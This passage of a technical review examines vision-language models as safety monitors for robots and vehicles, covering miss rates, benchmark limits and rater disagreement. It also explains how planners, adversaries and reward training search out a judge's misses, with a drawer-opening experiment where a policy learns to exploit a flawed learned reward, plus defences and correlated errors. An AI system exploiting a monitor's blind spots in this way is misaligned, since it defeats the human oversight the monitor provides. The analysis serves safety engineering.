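Farooq and colleagues also left the thresholds out of the prompt to avoid revealing the labelling rule. They instead defined "unsafe" in words as contact, collision, "extreme proximity" or an unavoidable immediate collision. A person reading that definition might well call a robot 55 cm from a pedestrian in a crowd "potentially unsafe". Some of the misses are probably disagreements about how close counts as "extreme proximity". The tests with sensor data support this reading, because the models received the obstacle distances and still almost never answered "unsafe".

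How much harm such misses would do depends on the answer the models gave instead. A robot that slows down whenever the verdict is "potentially unsafe" would be protected to some extent even if the model never used the stronger word. The early-warning part of the study works this way and treats "potentially unsafe" as the alarm. The warning has to come early enough for the robot to stop:

T_required = T_reaction + T_brake + T_margin

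The braking time is the robot's speed divided by its deceleration. A robot moving at 1 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s² needs half a second to stop. With half a second each for reaction and margin, it needs 1.5 seconds of warning. The researchers also limited how early a warning could come, to between one and five seconds beyond the required time, so that a model could not succeed by giving the alarm long before anything happened. InternVL, the least accurate of the three models overall, gave better early warnings than Qwen in several configurations. Farooq and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models "can support early robot-safety monitoring". Unsafe recall was near zero, so only the "potentially unsafe" warnings can support that conclusion.

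The 1.06% unsafe recall also comes from a narrow sample. Two-thirds of the unsafe frames come from three recordings of a single type of robot, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so there are far fewer than 1,419 separate dangerous events. The study included no frontier model, and larger models can do much better on other material. In the simulated driving tests of Cheng and colleagues, GPT-5-mini flagged about 90% of the unsafe frames, but those tests used named hazards with known rules, such as a stopped school bus. The 1.06% figure is therefore not a measure of unsafe recall for vision-language models in general, but it does show that a monitor can detect almost nothing despite a plausible prompt and reasonable-looking accuracy.

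### Confidence that rises with error

Farooq and colleagues also tested whether the models were less confident when they were wrong, by correlating the models' confidence in each verdict with whether it was right. If the confidence scores are useful, the correlation should be clearly positive.

With camera frames alone, Qwen's correlation was between 0.29 and 0.35, and LLaVA's was between 0.06 and 0.29. InternVL's was negative at every history length for which the researchers could calculate it, and was between −0.47 and −0.52 with 26 or more frames. In those settings, a person who reviewed InternVL's least confident verdicts would mostly have been checking correct ones. With sensor data, the correlation was slightly positive with 2 or 4 frames, negative with 6 to 24, and positive again with 26 to 32, so a developer who tested only one history length could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion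 about the others.

Even Qwen's positive correlation is weak evidence that it would work as a safety monitor. Safe frames make up 72% of the data and Qwen labels most of them correctly, so they dominate the calculation. The correlation therefore does not show whether Qwen is less confident when it misses an unsafe frame. Similarly, Saurabh and colleagues found that larger models' uncertainty about robot videos had little connection with their errors.

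### Risks in words, in videos and in the robot's own body

In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested larger models on ASIMOV-2.0, the successor to the benchmark of Sermanet and colleagues. These were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, which were leading models in September 2025. They also tested smaller models from the same companies. Other models created the benchmark's text, picture and video scenarios from American hospital injury reports and a list of limits on what robots can do.

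| Task | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the most likely injury | 319 written scenarios | 92.3% average for the three large models |
| Judge whether the injury would be severe | The same scenarios | 88.7% average for the three large models |
| Judge how an action changes the risk | The same scenarios | 74% for the top models |
| Judge the severity after the action | The same scenarios | 66% for the top models |
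| Recognise the risk in a video | 287 generated videos | 27 points below text for Opus 4.1, 40 for GPT-5 |
| Point to objects the robot may handle | 164 pictures, each with a constraint | Constraint violated in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The 92.3% comes from the easiest kind of question. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill in his mouth from his grandmother's pill case, and the model has to choose "poisoning" from four possible injuries. The question includes the information that an injury is likely, which a monitor watching a kitchen would not have. Human raters judged that only 6 of the 319 scenarios carried no risk of injury, so this part of the benchmark provides almost no evidence about false alarms.

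Questions about actions are closer to what a robot has to decide. In the same scenario, the proposed action is to tell the grandmother immediately. The model must work out whether this eliminates the risk, reduces it, increases it or has no effect. The effect depends on what she is likely to do next. Likewise, a robot that knows water damages laptops still has to predict whether a particular movement will carry a cup of water over a laptop.

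All three models scored above 90% at naming risks in text, so a 40-point loss on video would put GPT-5 between 50% and 60%. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost less. Of the 287 videos, 94 showed a realistic injury, so a model that always answered "no" when asked whether anyone could be hurt would have been right 67% of the time. Many of the other videos were deliberately confusing.

Jindal and colleagues also asked the models for the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer differed from the human one by 0.75 seconds on average, and by at most half a second in 56% of the videos. These figures don't separate early answers from late ones, which are worse. Stepping in half a second early only causes a needless interruption, but a robot that is half a second late can't prevent the injury. Gemini was more likely than GPT-5 to choose a moment slightly before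 the human one.

In the last task, the model must point to the objects a robot can handle within its physical limits. A typical set of limits is that each arm can carry 10 kg, heavier objects need both arms, and nothing over 20 kg may be lifted. A single point inside the outline of a forbidden object counts as a violation. The test is hard because every picture contains at least one forbidden object and the image generator was instructed to make the constraint difficult to follow. A 38.6% violation rate therefore doesn't mean that a robot would break its limits in four out of ten ordinary tasks. The measure can also make a model look safer than it is, because a model that pointed to nothing would get a perfect score.

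### Failing to see, to know or to apply the rule

Wrong verdicts that look the same in a confusion table can need quite different remedies.

Vision-language models sometimes miss the detail that matters. The clearest recent measurements concern gauges on industrial equipment, where a correct reading depends on a thin needle and small tick marks. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's previous robotics model read 23% of the instruments correctly, compared with 67% for Gemini 3.0 Flash, a general model, and 86% for the new robotics model. The new model reached 93% when it could also run code to zoom in and measure proportions. Developers can therefore reduce this weakness quickly. But a request for a gauge reading already specifies where to look. On a street, the model has to identify which details to enlarge, such as a foot over the kerb, without that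 guidance and while the car is moving.

In other cases the object is in plain view, but the model lacks information about it. Jindal and colleagues describe a robot with a simple clamp gripper that must not lift anything whose off-centre weight would make it rotate out of the clamp. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.1 all pointed to an unsafe place to grip the object in the picture. The missing information was where the object's weight lay. The shape and type of the gripper accounted for 26% of Opus 4.1's violations and 20% of GPT-5's. Jindal and colleagues suspect that the models' training data included little about such hardware.

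A model can also see the scene correctly, know the relevant facts, and still apply the rule backwards. One picture in the benchmark shows a climbing rope with a smoking, glowing section. The robot must not touch anything that is hot from friction, and the model is asked to point to items that meet this constraint. In its written reasoning, one Gemini model correctly attributed the smoke and glow to friction. It then returned the hot section because it took the request to be for objects that break the rule. A robot acting on that answer would have grasped the hot section. Temporal logic, by contrast, handles "not" exactly. Rules that combine several conditions were also a common source of errors, accounting for 15% of Opus 4.1's violations.

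Error rates also depend on how the question is asked and what form the answer takes. Graesser and Xu compared their model with Gemini 3.0 Flash on following safety constraints. Both were very accurate when they answered in words, but their model did better at marking a point on the picture, and Flash did better at drawing a box around an object. A test in one format is therefore weak evidence about a robot that uses another. Brunke and colleagues found far more of the necessary constraints when they asked GPT-4o about one object and relationship at a time. Farooq and colleagues tried several wordings, but they used the same prompt for all three models without adjusting it to any of them. Another prompt might have produced more "unsafe" verdicts, and probably more false alarms with them.

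Developers can remove the vagueness from a rule by writing it with numbers. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a benchmark for language models that direct humanoid robots, uses rules of the form "if a human is closer than 1.0 m, the maximum speed is 30%" because plain English leaves room for interpretation. Errors are easy to count with such rules, but a distance sensor and a line of code can also enforce them. The paper's stated reason for giving a language model a role in safety is that some rules depend on context, yet it leaves those rules to a later version of the benchmark.

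### When the human raters disagree

Measuring a model's error rate requires correct answers to compare against, and for semantic properties those answers come from people, who do not always agree. Jindal and colleagues collected labels from five raters for each written scenario and each video. They kept a video only if at least 60% of the raters agreed and the raters' choices of the last safe moment had a standard deviation under one second. For the pictures with constraints, they required 80% agreement.

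With five raters, 60% agreement can mean a vote of three to two. The two raters in the minority would be marked wrong on that video if they took the test. Some of a model's errors near this limit are therefore ones a sensible person would also make, and improving the model will not remove them.

Discarding the disputed cases makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also makes the test easier than real use. A driving agent will regularly encounter a pedestrian whom three people would describe as waiting to cross and two as waiting for a taxi, and it cannot skip that scene. Losing the videos with widely scattered times matters most, since they probably include the hazards that develop gradually, for which the right moment to intervene is hardest to judge. Error rates from ASIMOV-2.0 describe fairly clear cases, and there is no reason to expect the same rates in disputed ones.

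A majority vote also treats both kinds of disagreement alike. If two out of five raters think a scene is dangerous, the vote labels it safe, and a model that flags it is counted as raising a false alarm. A safety engineer might reasonably prefer to count the scene as unsafe when even one informed person objects, which would change the model's unsafe recall even though its verdicts stayed the same. Distance thresholds like those of Farooq and colleagues avoid the problem, but only by replacing the judgment people disagree about with a sensor measurement.

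### Do larger and newer models do better?

Larger models tend to judge safety more accurately, but not consistently. In ASIMOV-2.0, GPT-5-mini was 20 points less accurate than GPT-5 at naming the risk in a text and 19 points less accurate at judging whether it was severe. The even smaller GPT-5-nano was only 5 points below GPT-5 on the first task, but 17 points below on the second. The gap matters for robots because the small models are the ones that can run on board and answer quickly.

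Jindal and colleagues varied how much text each model could produce before answering and found that more reasoning reduced violations of the robot's constraints, especially for small models. For the GPT models, going from medium to high effort did not reliably reduce violations further. They then trained a Gemini robotics model on 200 additional pictures with constraints, teaching it to list every object and mark each one as allowed or forbidden before answering. A further stage of training penalised any point that landed on a forbidden object. The trained model had the lowest violation rate of all the models tested, and its reasoning was half as long as before. Some of the gain may reflect familiarity with the pictures' style, since the training and test pictures came from the same process. Still, the fault is not a deep limit of the technology, since 200 examples could largely repair it.

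Newer models have since replaced the three large ones in that study. Graesser and Xu reported in April 2026 that Google DeepMind's robotics models were 6% better than Gemini 3.0 Flash at perceiving injury risks in text and 10% better in video. Three months later, in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) reported that the new model outperformed ER 1.6 and other frontier models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. In their demonstration, the model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and let it resume work only once the area was clear. The comparison and the demonstration show progress, but neither measures how often the model overlooks a person.

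The same model identified when a key event happens in a video, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. An error of that size may be tolerable for a robot filling a cup, but a car at 50 km/h travels 13 metres in that time.

ASIMOV-Agentic, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduced alongside the new model, moves from questions about pictures to decisions. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, a list of the company's benchmarks, it tests four abilities:

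- refusing tasks that break the robot's operating limits
- triggering a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close
- withholding tasks that the model controlling the movements is unlikely to manage
- asking a person for help when an instruction or a scene is unclear

The ability to ask for missing information matters a good deal for semantic rules, because a model that can ask whether the mug is full does not have to guess. A benchmark that accepts only "safe" or "unsafe" gives no credit for asking. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), still tells users not to use the new model in safety-critical work such as healthcare and transport.

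Tests on physical robots are only beginning to include current frontier models. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six of them four unsafe instructions. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object. This tests whether a model declines a request whose wording reveals the harm. A request to carry a cup to a shelf mentions no hazard, so the model has to notice one, such as a nearby laptop, on its own. The same study measured a rapid rise in skill. On four handling tasks, such as stacking bowls and putting the cap on a pen, Astra scored 33 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol.

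Another gap is in how benchmarks measure timing. The survey *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists benchmarks that test whether a model reacts in time in simulation or identifies the right moment in a video. It finds none that measures the whole delay on a real robot, from when the danger appears to when the robot responds.

Models that get better at catching danger can also raise more false alarms. *LEASH* (2026), which tests the safety of robots controlled by foundation models, found that some models become overly cautious when people are present. In a home or hospital, where people are nearly always present, this caution could keep a robot from doing much of its work.

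## Why does good average accuracy fail under attack or optimisation?

A measured error rate describes the scenes in the test. If testers draw unsafe scenes from some distribution and the model misses 1% of them, they have learned that

P(g(x) false | h(x) true) = 0.01 for x drawn from that distribution.

A safety rule that begins with "always" needs the half of the grounding assumption that rules out misses, which is a stronger statement:

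for every scene x the system can meet, if h(x) is true, then g(x) is true.

A model can be very accurate on average and still fail in the worst case, because a single misjudged scene is enough. If scenes arrive by chance, a misjudged scene that turns up once in a million drives causes trouble about once in a million drives. But if a process such as an attack or optimisation selects scenes because the model misjudges them, that rare scene can turn up every time.

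### Three searches for the judge's mistakes

An adversary searches by altering the scene or the text until the verdict changes. A planner or learner rewarded for passing the judge also searches, because it keeps whatever passes, even though nobody intends harm. A verifier searches for inputs that satisfy a formula, and it accepts an input even if the model is wrong about it.

The mistakes that solvers and planners find have different effects. A solver looking for violations tends to find false alarms, such as the noise inputs in Mangal and colleagues' study. These false alarms block a proof and waste engineers' time. A planner finds misses, because a miss lets it carry out a plan that the judge should have stopped. A solver used to construct a plan that satisfies the formula is also acting as a planner, so it will find misses too.

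In simulation and on real robots, published attacks have degraded vision-language models and vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and concludes that most known attacks have no principled countermeasure.

### Fifty ways to carry the cup

Suppose a judge checks the robot arm's plans before the arm moves, and passes 10% of unsafe plans and 95% of safe ones. If plans arrive at random and 5% are unsafe, then 10,000 plans include 500 unsafe ones, of which 50 pass, and 9,500 safe ones, of which 9,025 pass. Only 50 of the 9,075 plans that pass, or about 0.6%, are unsafe.

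Now suppose a planner prefers short paths, and the shortest path for the cup crosses the laptop. When the judge rejects that path, the planner changes the height or the angle a little and asks again. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least one of 50 unsafe variants passes is

1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 0.995.

The judge is exactly as accurate as before. It still catches 90% of unsafe plans, but the planner needs only one to get through.

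Variants of the same path look alike, so the judge's misses will probably not be independent. The table compares three judges that all miss 10% of unsafe plans on average.

| Pattern of misses | 1 variant | 10 variants | 50 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent for every variant | 10% | 65% | 99.5% |
| None in half of the tasks, 20% of variants in the other half | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| Every variant in one task out of ten, none in the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

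An ordinary test with one plan per task cannot tell these judges apart. Testers would have to give the judge many variants of each unsafe plan to find out which pattern applies. The last row is also less reassuring than it looks, because in one task out of ten the planner succeeds at the first attempt, and a robot that repeats that task will succeed every time. The 99.5% figure is not an upper limit either. A planner that receives a score instead of a yes or no can move towards higher scores, which is faster than guessing.

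Random proposals can also cause trouble when safe plans are rare. On a crowded desk where only 5% of proposals are safe, the same judge would pass 4.75% of all proposals correctly and 9.5% wrongly, so two-thirds of the accepted plans would be unsafe. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) derives the general result for choosing among independent samples. False approvals limit the share of accepted samples that are good, however many the system draws, whereas false rejections only slow the search. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same effect in mathematical problems. When human experts rechecked answers that had passed an automatic checker, the share of wrong answers was higher for problems that had needed more attempts. A plan therefore deserves less trust if many others were rejected before it passed.

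### A robot that learned to open the wrong drawer

Training a robot on a judge's scores is a slower version of the same search. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The reward came from Robometer, a learned model that scores a recording from eight frames and the written instruction. The simulator recorded which drawer moved, but Robometer did not receive that record. Before training, the arm opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of runs and the wrong one in 14.1%. The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points.

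| Source of the reward | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, a second learned model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

A developer who watched only the success rate would have been satisfied with all three. Robometer also looked accurate beforehand, scoring a successful run above a failed one 85% of the time. But most of the failed runs had achieved very little, so they were easy to mark down. When the failed run had opened the wrong drawer, Robometer ranked the pair correctly only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

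Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that rewards high scores but penalises departures from the original behaviour:

new frequency of a run ∝ old frequency × exp(r/β)

Here r is the run's score and β sets how strongly training holds the robot to its original behaviour. When β is large, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all runs. Runs that opened the wrong drawer averaged 0.61, against 0.64 for successes and 0.32 overall, so both outcomes became more common. Wrong-drawer runs increased despite scoring below successes because they scored above runs that did almost nothing, which became rarer. Under stronger optimisation, the highest-scoring runs come to dominate. In one set of experiments these were wrong-drawer runs, so the success rate fell.

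The error carried over to a real arm, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training on Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on the simulator's record. These are small policies on simple tasks, and opening the wrong drawer is harmless in itself. The error is still semantic, because Robometer detected that a drawer was opening but gave too little weight to which drawer the instruction named.

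*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a more complete failure, in which a robot trained only on a vision-language model's verdicts earned increasing predicted reward but never completed the task. Such verdicts can be wrong even in obvious cases. According to *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave the maximum score to a run that ended with a toy monkey still hanging above the towel it was supposed to be on.

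Imperfect judges can still be useful for training. *Large Reward Models* (2026) improved robots' performance on four real handling tasks by using scores from a specially trained vision-language model. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained a language model to write programs using another model's verdicts as the reward. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model ended at 0.869 on real software tests, close to the 0.884 it reached when those tests supplied the reward. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its results peaked early and then declined while the judge's scores kept rising. Each figure comes from a single training run. However, the average can improve while one particular failure becomes more common, as the drawer experiment showed.

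### Keeping the judge out of training

The most direct defence is to train on a different signal and use the judge only to check the result. In the drawer experiment, training on the simulator's record raised success at least as much as training on Robometer did, and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed. A policy trained without the judge's scores has not been rewarded for failures the judge misses, so the judge's measured error rate remains more informative about that policy. A driving program trained on a model's safety scores, as in VLM-SAFE, would lose this benefit if the same model later monitored it.

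The separation is easy to undo by accident. Developers who keep adjusting a planner until the judge passes it are doing the search themselves. A planner that revises its plan after each rejection does the same while the robot is running. RoboGuard avoids this runtime search by discarding a rejected plan instead of requesting a revision.

Where no other reward exists, Luo and colleagues propose a check before training. Developers let the untrained policy act, label each run by what really happened, and compare the judge's average scores for each label. If dangerous runs score higher than the runs they could replace, training will probably make the dangerous runs more common. The check needs 120 to 512 runs, whereas training once takes 5,040. It predicted the outcome correctly in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made the prediction before training. It covers only the kinds of failure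 that somebody has thought to label.

They also repaired the reward itself. After each simulated run, the program put every object that the instruction did not name back in its original place, rendered the images again and gave them to Robometer. Runs that opened the wrong drawer then scored 0.19 on average, below the average of 0.27 for all runs. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. The repair needs a simulator. It also would not help with the cup and the laptop, because the instruction names the cup and the laptop has not moved, so the new images would be the same as the old ones.

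### Several views and sensors

Requiring several judges to approve a plan reduces misses if their mistakes are unrelated. If each judge misses 10% of unsafe plans independently, two judges would both miss 1% and three would all miss 0.1%. The planner with 50 variants would still get an unsafe plan past two judges about 40% of the time and past three about 5% of the time. Three judges would also reject more safe plans. If each passes 95% of safe plans, only 86% would pass all three. Judges that look at the same picture are unlikely to be independent, which is the reason to give them different views or sensors.

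Disagreement between views can also reveal tampering. *AD²* (2026) proposes a classifier that compares images from three car cameras with overlapping fields of view, and compares each moment with the next, since an attack should make them inconsistent. Li and colleagues argue more generally that an attack is harder to hide the more channels the attacker has to alter consistently.

Adding a sensor does not automatically provide this protection. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five camera-radar systems against eight kinds of image disturbance and three kinds of radar disturbance. Combining the sensors did not make the systems inherently robust, largely because current designs rely mainly on the camera. The study recommends that a car estimate each sensor's reliability as it drives, check whether the sensors agree and switch away from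 one that fails. It bases these recommendations on the failures it observed, but does not test them.

The sensor also has to measure something relevant to the rule. Radar can confirm that a person is standing at the kerb but not that the person is about to cross. A force sensor in the gripper would be more useful for the cup, because a full mug weighs more than an empty one whatever the camera shows. Some protection need not depend on the verdict. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and vehicles, points out that interference with sensors can cause unsafe movement that no semantic check detects. It recommends hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands as the machine moves. For example, a limit on the arm's speed reduces the harm from a missed hazard, though it would not prevent water from spilling on a laptop.

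### Limits on the planner's search

Designers can limit how many plans a planner may submit. If the judge's misses are independent, a limit of five unsafe variants lowers the chance that at least one passes from 99.5% to 41%. A limit of one lowers it to 10%, which is the judge's ordinary miss rate and the lowest chance possible with any limit.

Current robot software increasingly relies on a verifier to choose among candidate actions. *RoboMonkey* (2025) had a robot model generate up to 10,000 candidate actions at a time and reported that the error of the chosen action fell by 59.3%, assuming a verifier that always picks the best candidate. *DiVeR* (2026) trains a verifier to focus on the moments when the candidates differ most, such as just before the gripper closes, which are also the moments when a wrong choice does the most damage.

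*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that picking the highest-scoring of N answers exploits the judge's errors when N is large. It also presents a selection rule that is pessimistic about uncertain scores, and proves that the rule's performance does not get worse as N grows. These results concern the expected quality of a language model's answers, so they do not show that every selected answer is safe.

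In the drawer experiment, holding the policy close to its original behaviour only delayed the problem. Wrong-drawer failures had increased at every checkpoint, and they increased further as the policy moved away from its starting point.

Another kind of limit keeps the planner away from situations unlike those in the model's training data. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on pictures of a simulated car but left out any in which the car entered a forbidden region. When the model had to simulate the car driving into that region, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place instead, so a planner that relied on this prediction would have taken the route.

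Their filter trains several predictors on the same data and measures how much they disagree. It then calculates a safety margin:

margin = min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

Here z is the compressed state of the scene, ℓ(z) is negative when a classifier recognises a failure, u is the disagreement between the predictors, ε is the largest disagreement permitted, and κ is a positive scaling factor. The margin is negative when the classifier recognises a failure or the predictors disagree too much, so the filter steers the robot away from both kinds of state. The filter prevented failures in simulation and on a real arm, including in a game of Jenga in which a person controlled the arm remotely, even though its training data covered few of the ways a tower can fall.

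The statistical guarantee is narrower than that result because Seo and colleagues set ε using only familiar data. It ensures that the filter accepts familiar movements at a chosen rate, but doesn't limit how many unfamiliar ones the filter also accepts. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a later filter that keeps comparing the predicted state with what the cameras then show, and becomes more conservative when its recent predictions have been poor. Both filters measure uncertainty about how the scene will develop, so neither would catch a judge that labels an opaque mug empty with high confidence.

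### What certified robustness covers

A robustness certificate is a proof that a model's answer will stay the same for every change to the input up to a stated size. It is a worst-case guarantee, unlike a test result, and it holds against any attacker who stays within the limit. The usual method for large models is randomised smoothing. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, adapted it to models that write answers:

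1. The program makes many copies of the image and adds different random noise to each.
2. The model answers the question for every copy, and a second model groups answers that mean the same thing.
3. The program returns the most common answer, and calculates a lower bound p on the probability that a noisy copy produces it.
4. If p is above one half, no change to the image smaller than R = σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the majority answer.

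Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The proof works because a small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the votes stay the same. Seferis and colleagues also suggest using the method for robots with a fixed list of commands, such as "base-stop" and "gripper-open", by treating each command as a possible answer.

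With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius R is about 1.16, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values in the picture. If those values run from 0 to 1, turning a single black pixel white is a change of √3, or about 1.73, which the certificate does not cover. It does cover faint changes across the whole picture, such as moving every colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel image by 0.3% of its range. Extensions of the method deal with some geometric changes, including rotation.

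This measure of size does not track changes in meaning. The same pedestrian at dusk, or in a different coat, produces a picture far outside the radius, so a certificate for the daytime picture does not cover the evening one. A change in meaning can also fall within the radius. A distant pedestrian's foot may take up four pixels. If the foot moves over the kerb and the colour values of those pixels change by 0.3 each, the new picture is only 1.04 away from the old one. A certificate with radius 1.16 then guarantees the same verdict for both, although the person is waiting in one and stepping out in the other, and a larger radius would include more changes of this kind.

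The certificate also does not show whether the answer is right. If the model classifies a dangerous scene as safe, the certificate proves that small changes to the picture will not correct the error.

Certification is also slow. Seferis and colleagues needed about 38 seconds on four A100 processors to certify one answer with 1,000 noisy copies. With 100 copies, they needed 2.8 seconds but certified a radius only about 60% as large. They also tested whether a model would keep refusing harmful written requests when an attacker tampered with the accompanying image. The method certified most but not all of the refusals they examined in detail. The guarantee does not cover changes to the text.

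In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended the proof to an attacker who changes the image and the text together. Separate certificates for image and text would not be enough, because a combination can be unsafe when neither part is. They tested a safety classifier on 400 internet memes of this kind. When the attacker could add three tokens (words or parts of words) to the end of the text and change the image by up to 0.5, the certificate covered 38% of the examples. With five or more added tokens, it covered almost none. When the attacker could replace words anywhere in the text, the certificate held for an average of only 0.33 changed tokens, because changing one or two words is often enough to make an unsafe message safe, or the reverse.

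These figures also depend on a very cautious threshold. The smoothed classifier reports "unsafe" if the model flags more than about one noisy copy in 22,000. That makes a warning hard to suppress, but a harmless input would also trigger a warning if the model wrongly flagged one copy in 10,000. A full certificate took about 500 seconds per example, and a faster version with smaller guarantees took 44 seconds.

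Li and colleagues add that a certificate for a robot would have to cover a whole trajectory, since small errors in individual frames accumulate as the robot moves, and they list this as an open problem. Even a certificate for a whole trajectory would not stop the planner with the cup, because its 50 paths over the laptop are different movements that produce visibly different pictures, and certifying the judge's verdict on one path does not restrict its verdict on another.

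## When is it circular for one learned system to certify another?

Suppose a company wants to show that a learned driving policy, which turns camera images into steering and braking, yields to pedestrians. The company runs the policy through 10,000 simulated crossings, and a vision-language model approves 9,990 of them. Critics often call such evidence circular, by which they can mean three things. The definitional charge is that the company has defined "unsafe" as whatever the model labels unsafe. The statistical charge is that the policy and the judge fail on the same scenes, so the judge approves the policy's mistakes. The evidential charge is that similar models wrote or labelled the tests used to validate the judge. One charge can apply to a system without the others, and each needs a different remedy.

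### When the verdict becomes the definition

The company wants to know how often the car proceeds when somebody is actually about to cross, meaning h(x) is true. It has measured how often the car proceeds when the model's verdict, g(x), is true. If the company defines danger as whatever makes g(x) true, the two rates are the same and the grounding assumption holds automatically. But the assumption would also hold for a model that labelled every scene safe, which would have approved all 10,000 crossings.

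Few developers write such a definition down, but the way a study counts failures usually implies it. For example, the 0% violation rate of Brunke and colleagues' semantic safety filter covered only the constraints that GPT-4o had drafted. The claim becomes circular when someone shortens "the arm broke none of GPT-4o's constraints" to "the arm was safe".

Checking the model's judgments against a record of what happened that does not depend on the model avoids the circularity. A simulator can supply this record, but on a real street people have to. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated arm try to put a cube in a tray while a vision-language model judged each attempt from a picture. The simulator separately recorded whether the cube lay still in the tray with the gripper open. This record alone determined success, so they could count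 the failures that the model approved.

### When the policy and the judge err together

Suppose the policy acts wrongly in 5% of scenes and the judge gives a wrong verdict in 10%, either by approving a bad action or rejecting a good one. A bad action gets through only when both err. If their errors are independent, this happens in 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of scenes, so the judge rejects 90% of the policy's bad actions.

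An error correlation, ρ, measures how far the errors coincide. It is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they always occur together. If the policy errs with probability p and the judge with probability q, then

P(both err) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

With ρ = 0.5, this gives 0.005 + 0.5 × 0.0654, or about 3.8% of scenes. The policy errs in 5% of scenes, so the judge now catches about a quarter of its errors.

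| Error correlation | Both err | Policy's errors caught | Scenes in which the judge objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% | 14.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% | 12.7% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 25% | 7.5% |
| 0.69 (highest possible here) | 5.0% | 0% | 5.0% |

The judge is 90% accurate in every row, so engineers cannot tell from its accuracy which row applies. The number of objections can also mislead them, because a more correlated judge objects less often and makes the policy look better. At a correlation of 0.5, about 4.1% of the actions that the judge approves are wrong, hardly fewer than the 5% without a judge. To find the right row, engineers have to test the judge on the policy's own failures rather than on a general collection of dangerous scenes.

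### How correlated are models' errors?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

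A safe-or-unsafe verdict has only one wrong answer, so for a monitor the useful question is how often two models are wrong about the same scene. Accurate models match often simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that corrects for this:

k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

"Observed" is the share of questions on which the two models are both right or both wrong, and "expected" is the share if they erred independently. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would match on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they match on 91%, k is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The researchers' version also uses the models' probabilities and distinguishes between different wrong answers. Among 130 language models, the overlap in mistakes rose with accuracy, even between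 models from different developers. In a separate test, all nine judge models gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, after adjusting for those models' accuracy.

Three studies report ordinary correlations, which can be used in the formula for joint errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tests models that choose the better of two written answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tests whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compares 17 vision-language models on questions about pictures.

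| Models compared | Mean error correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language models from the same family | 0.67 | Bugaud |
| Vision-language models from different families | 0.53 | Bugaud |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Nine language models from seven families | 0.39 | Kohli |
| A frontier model and a small open model | 0.07 | Hossain and colleagues |

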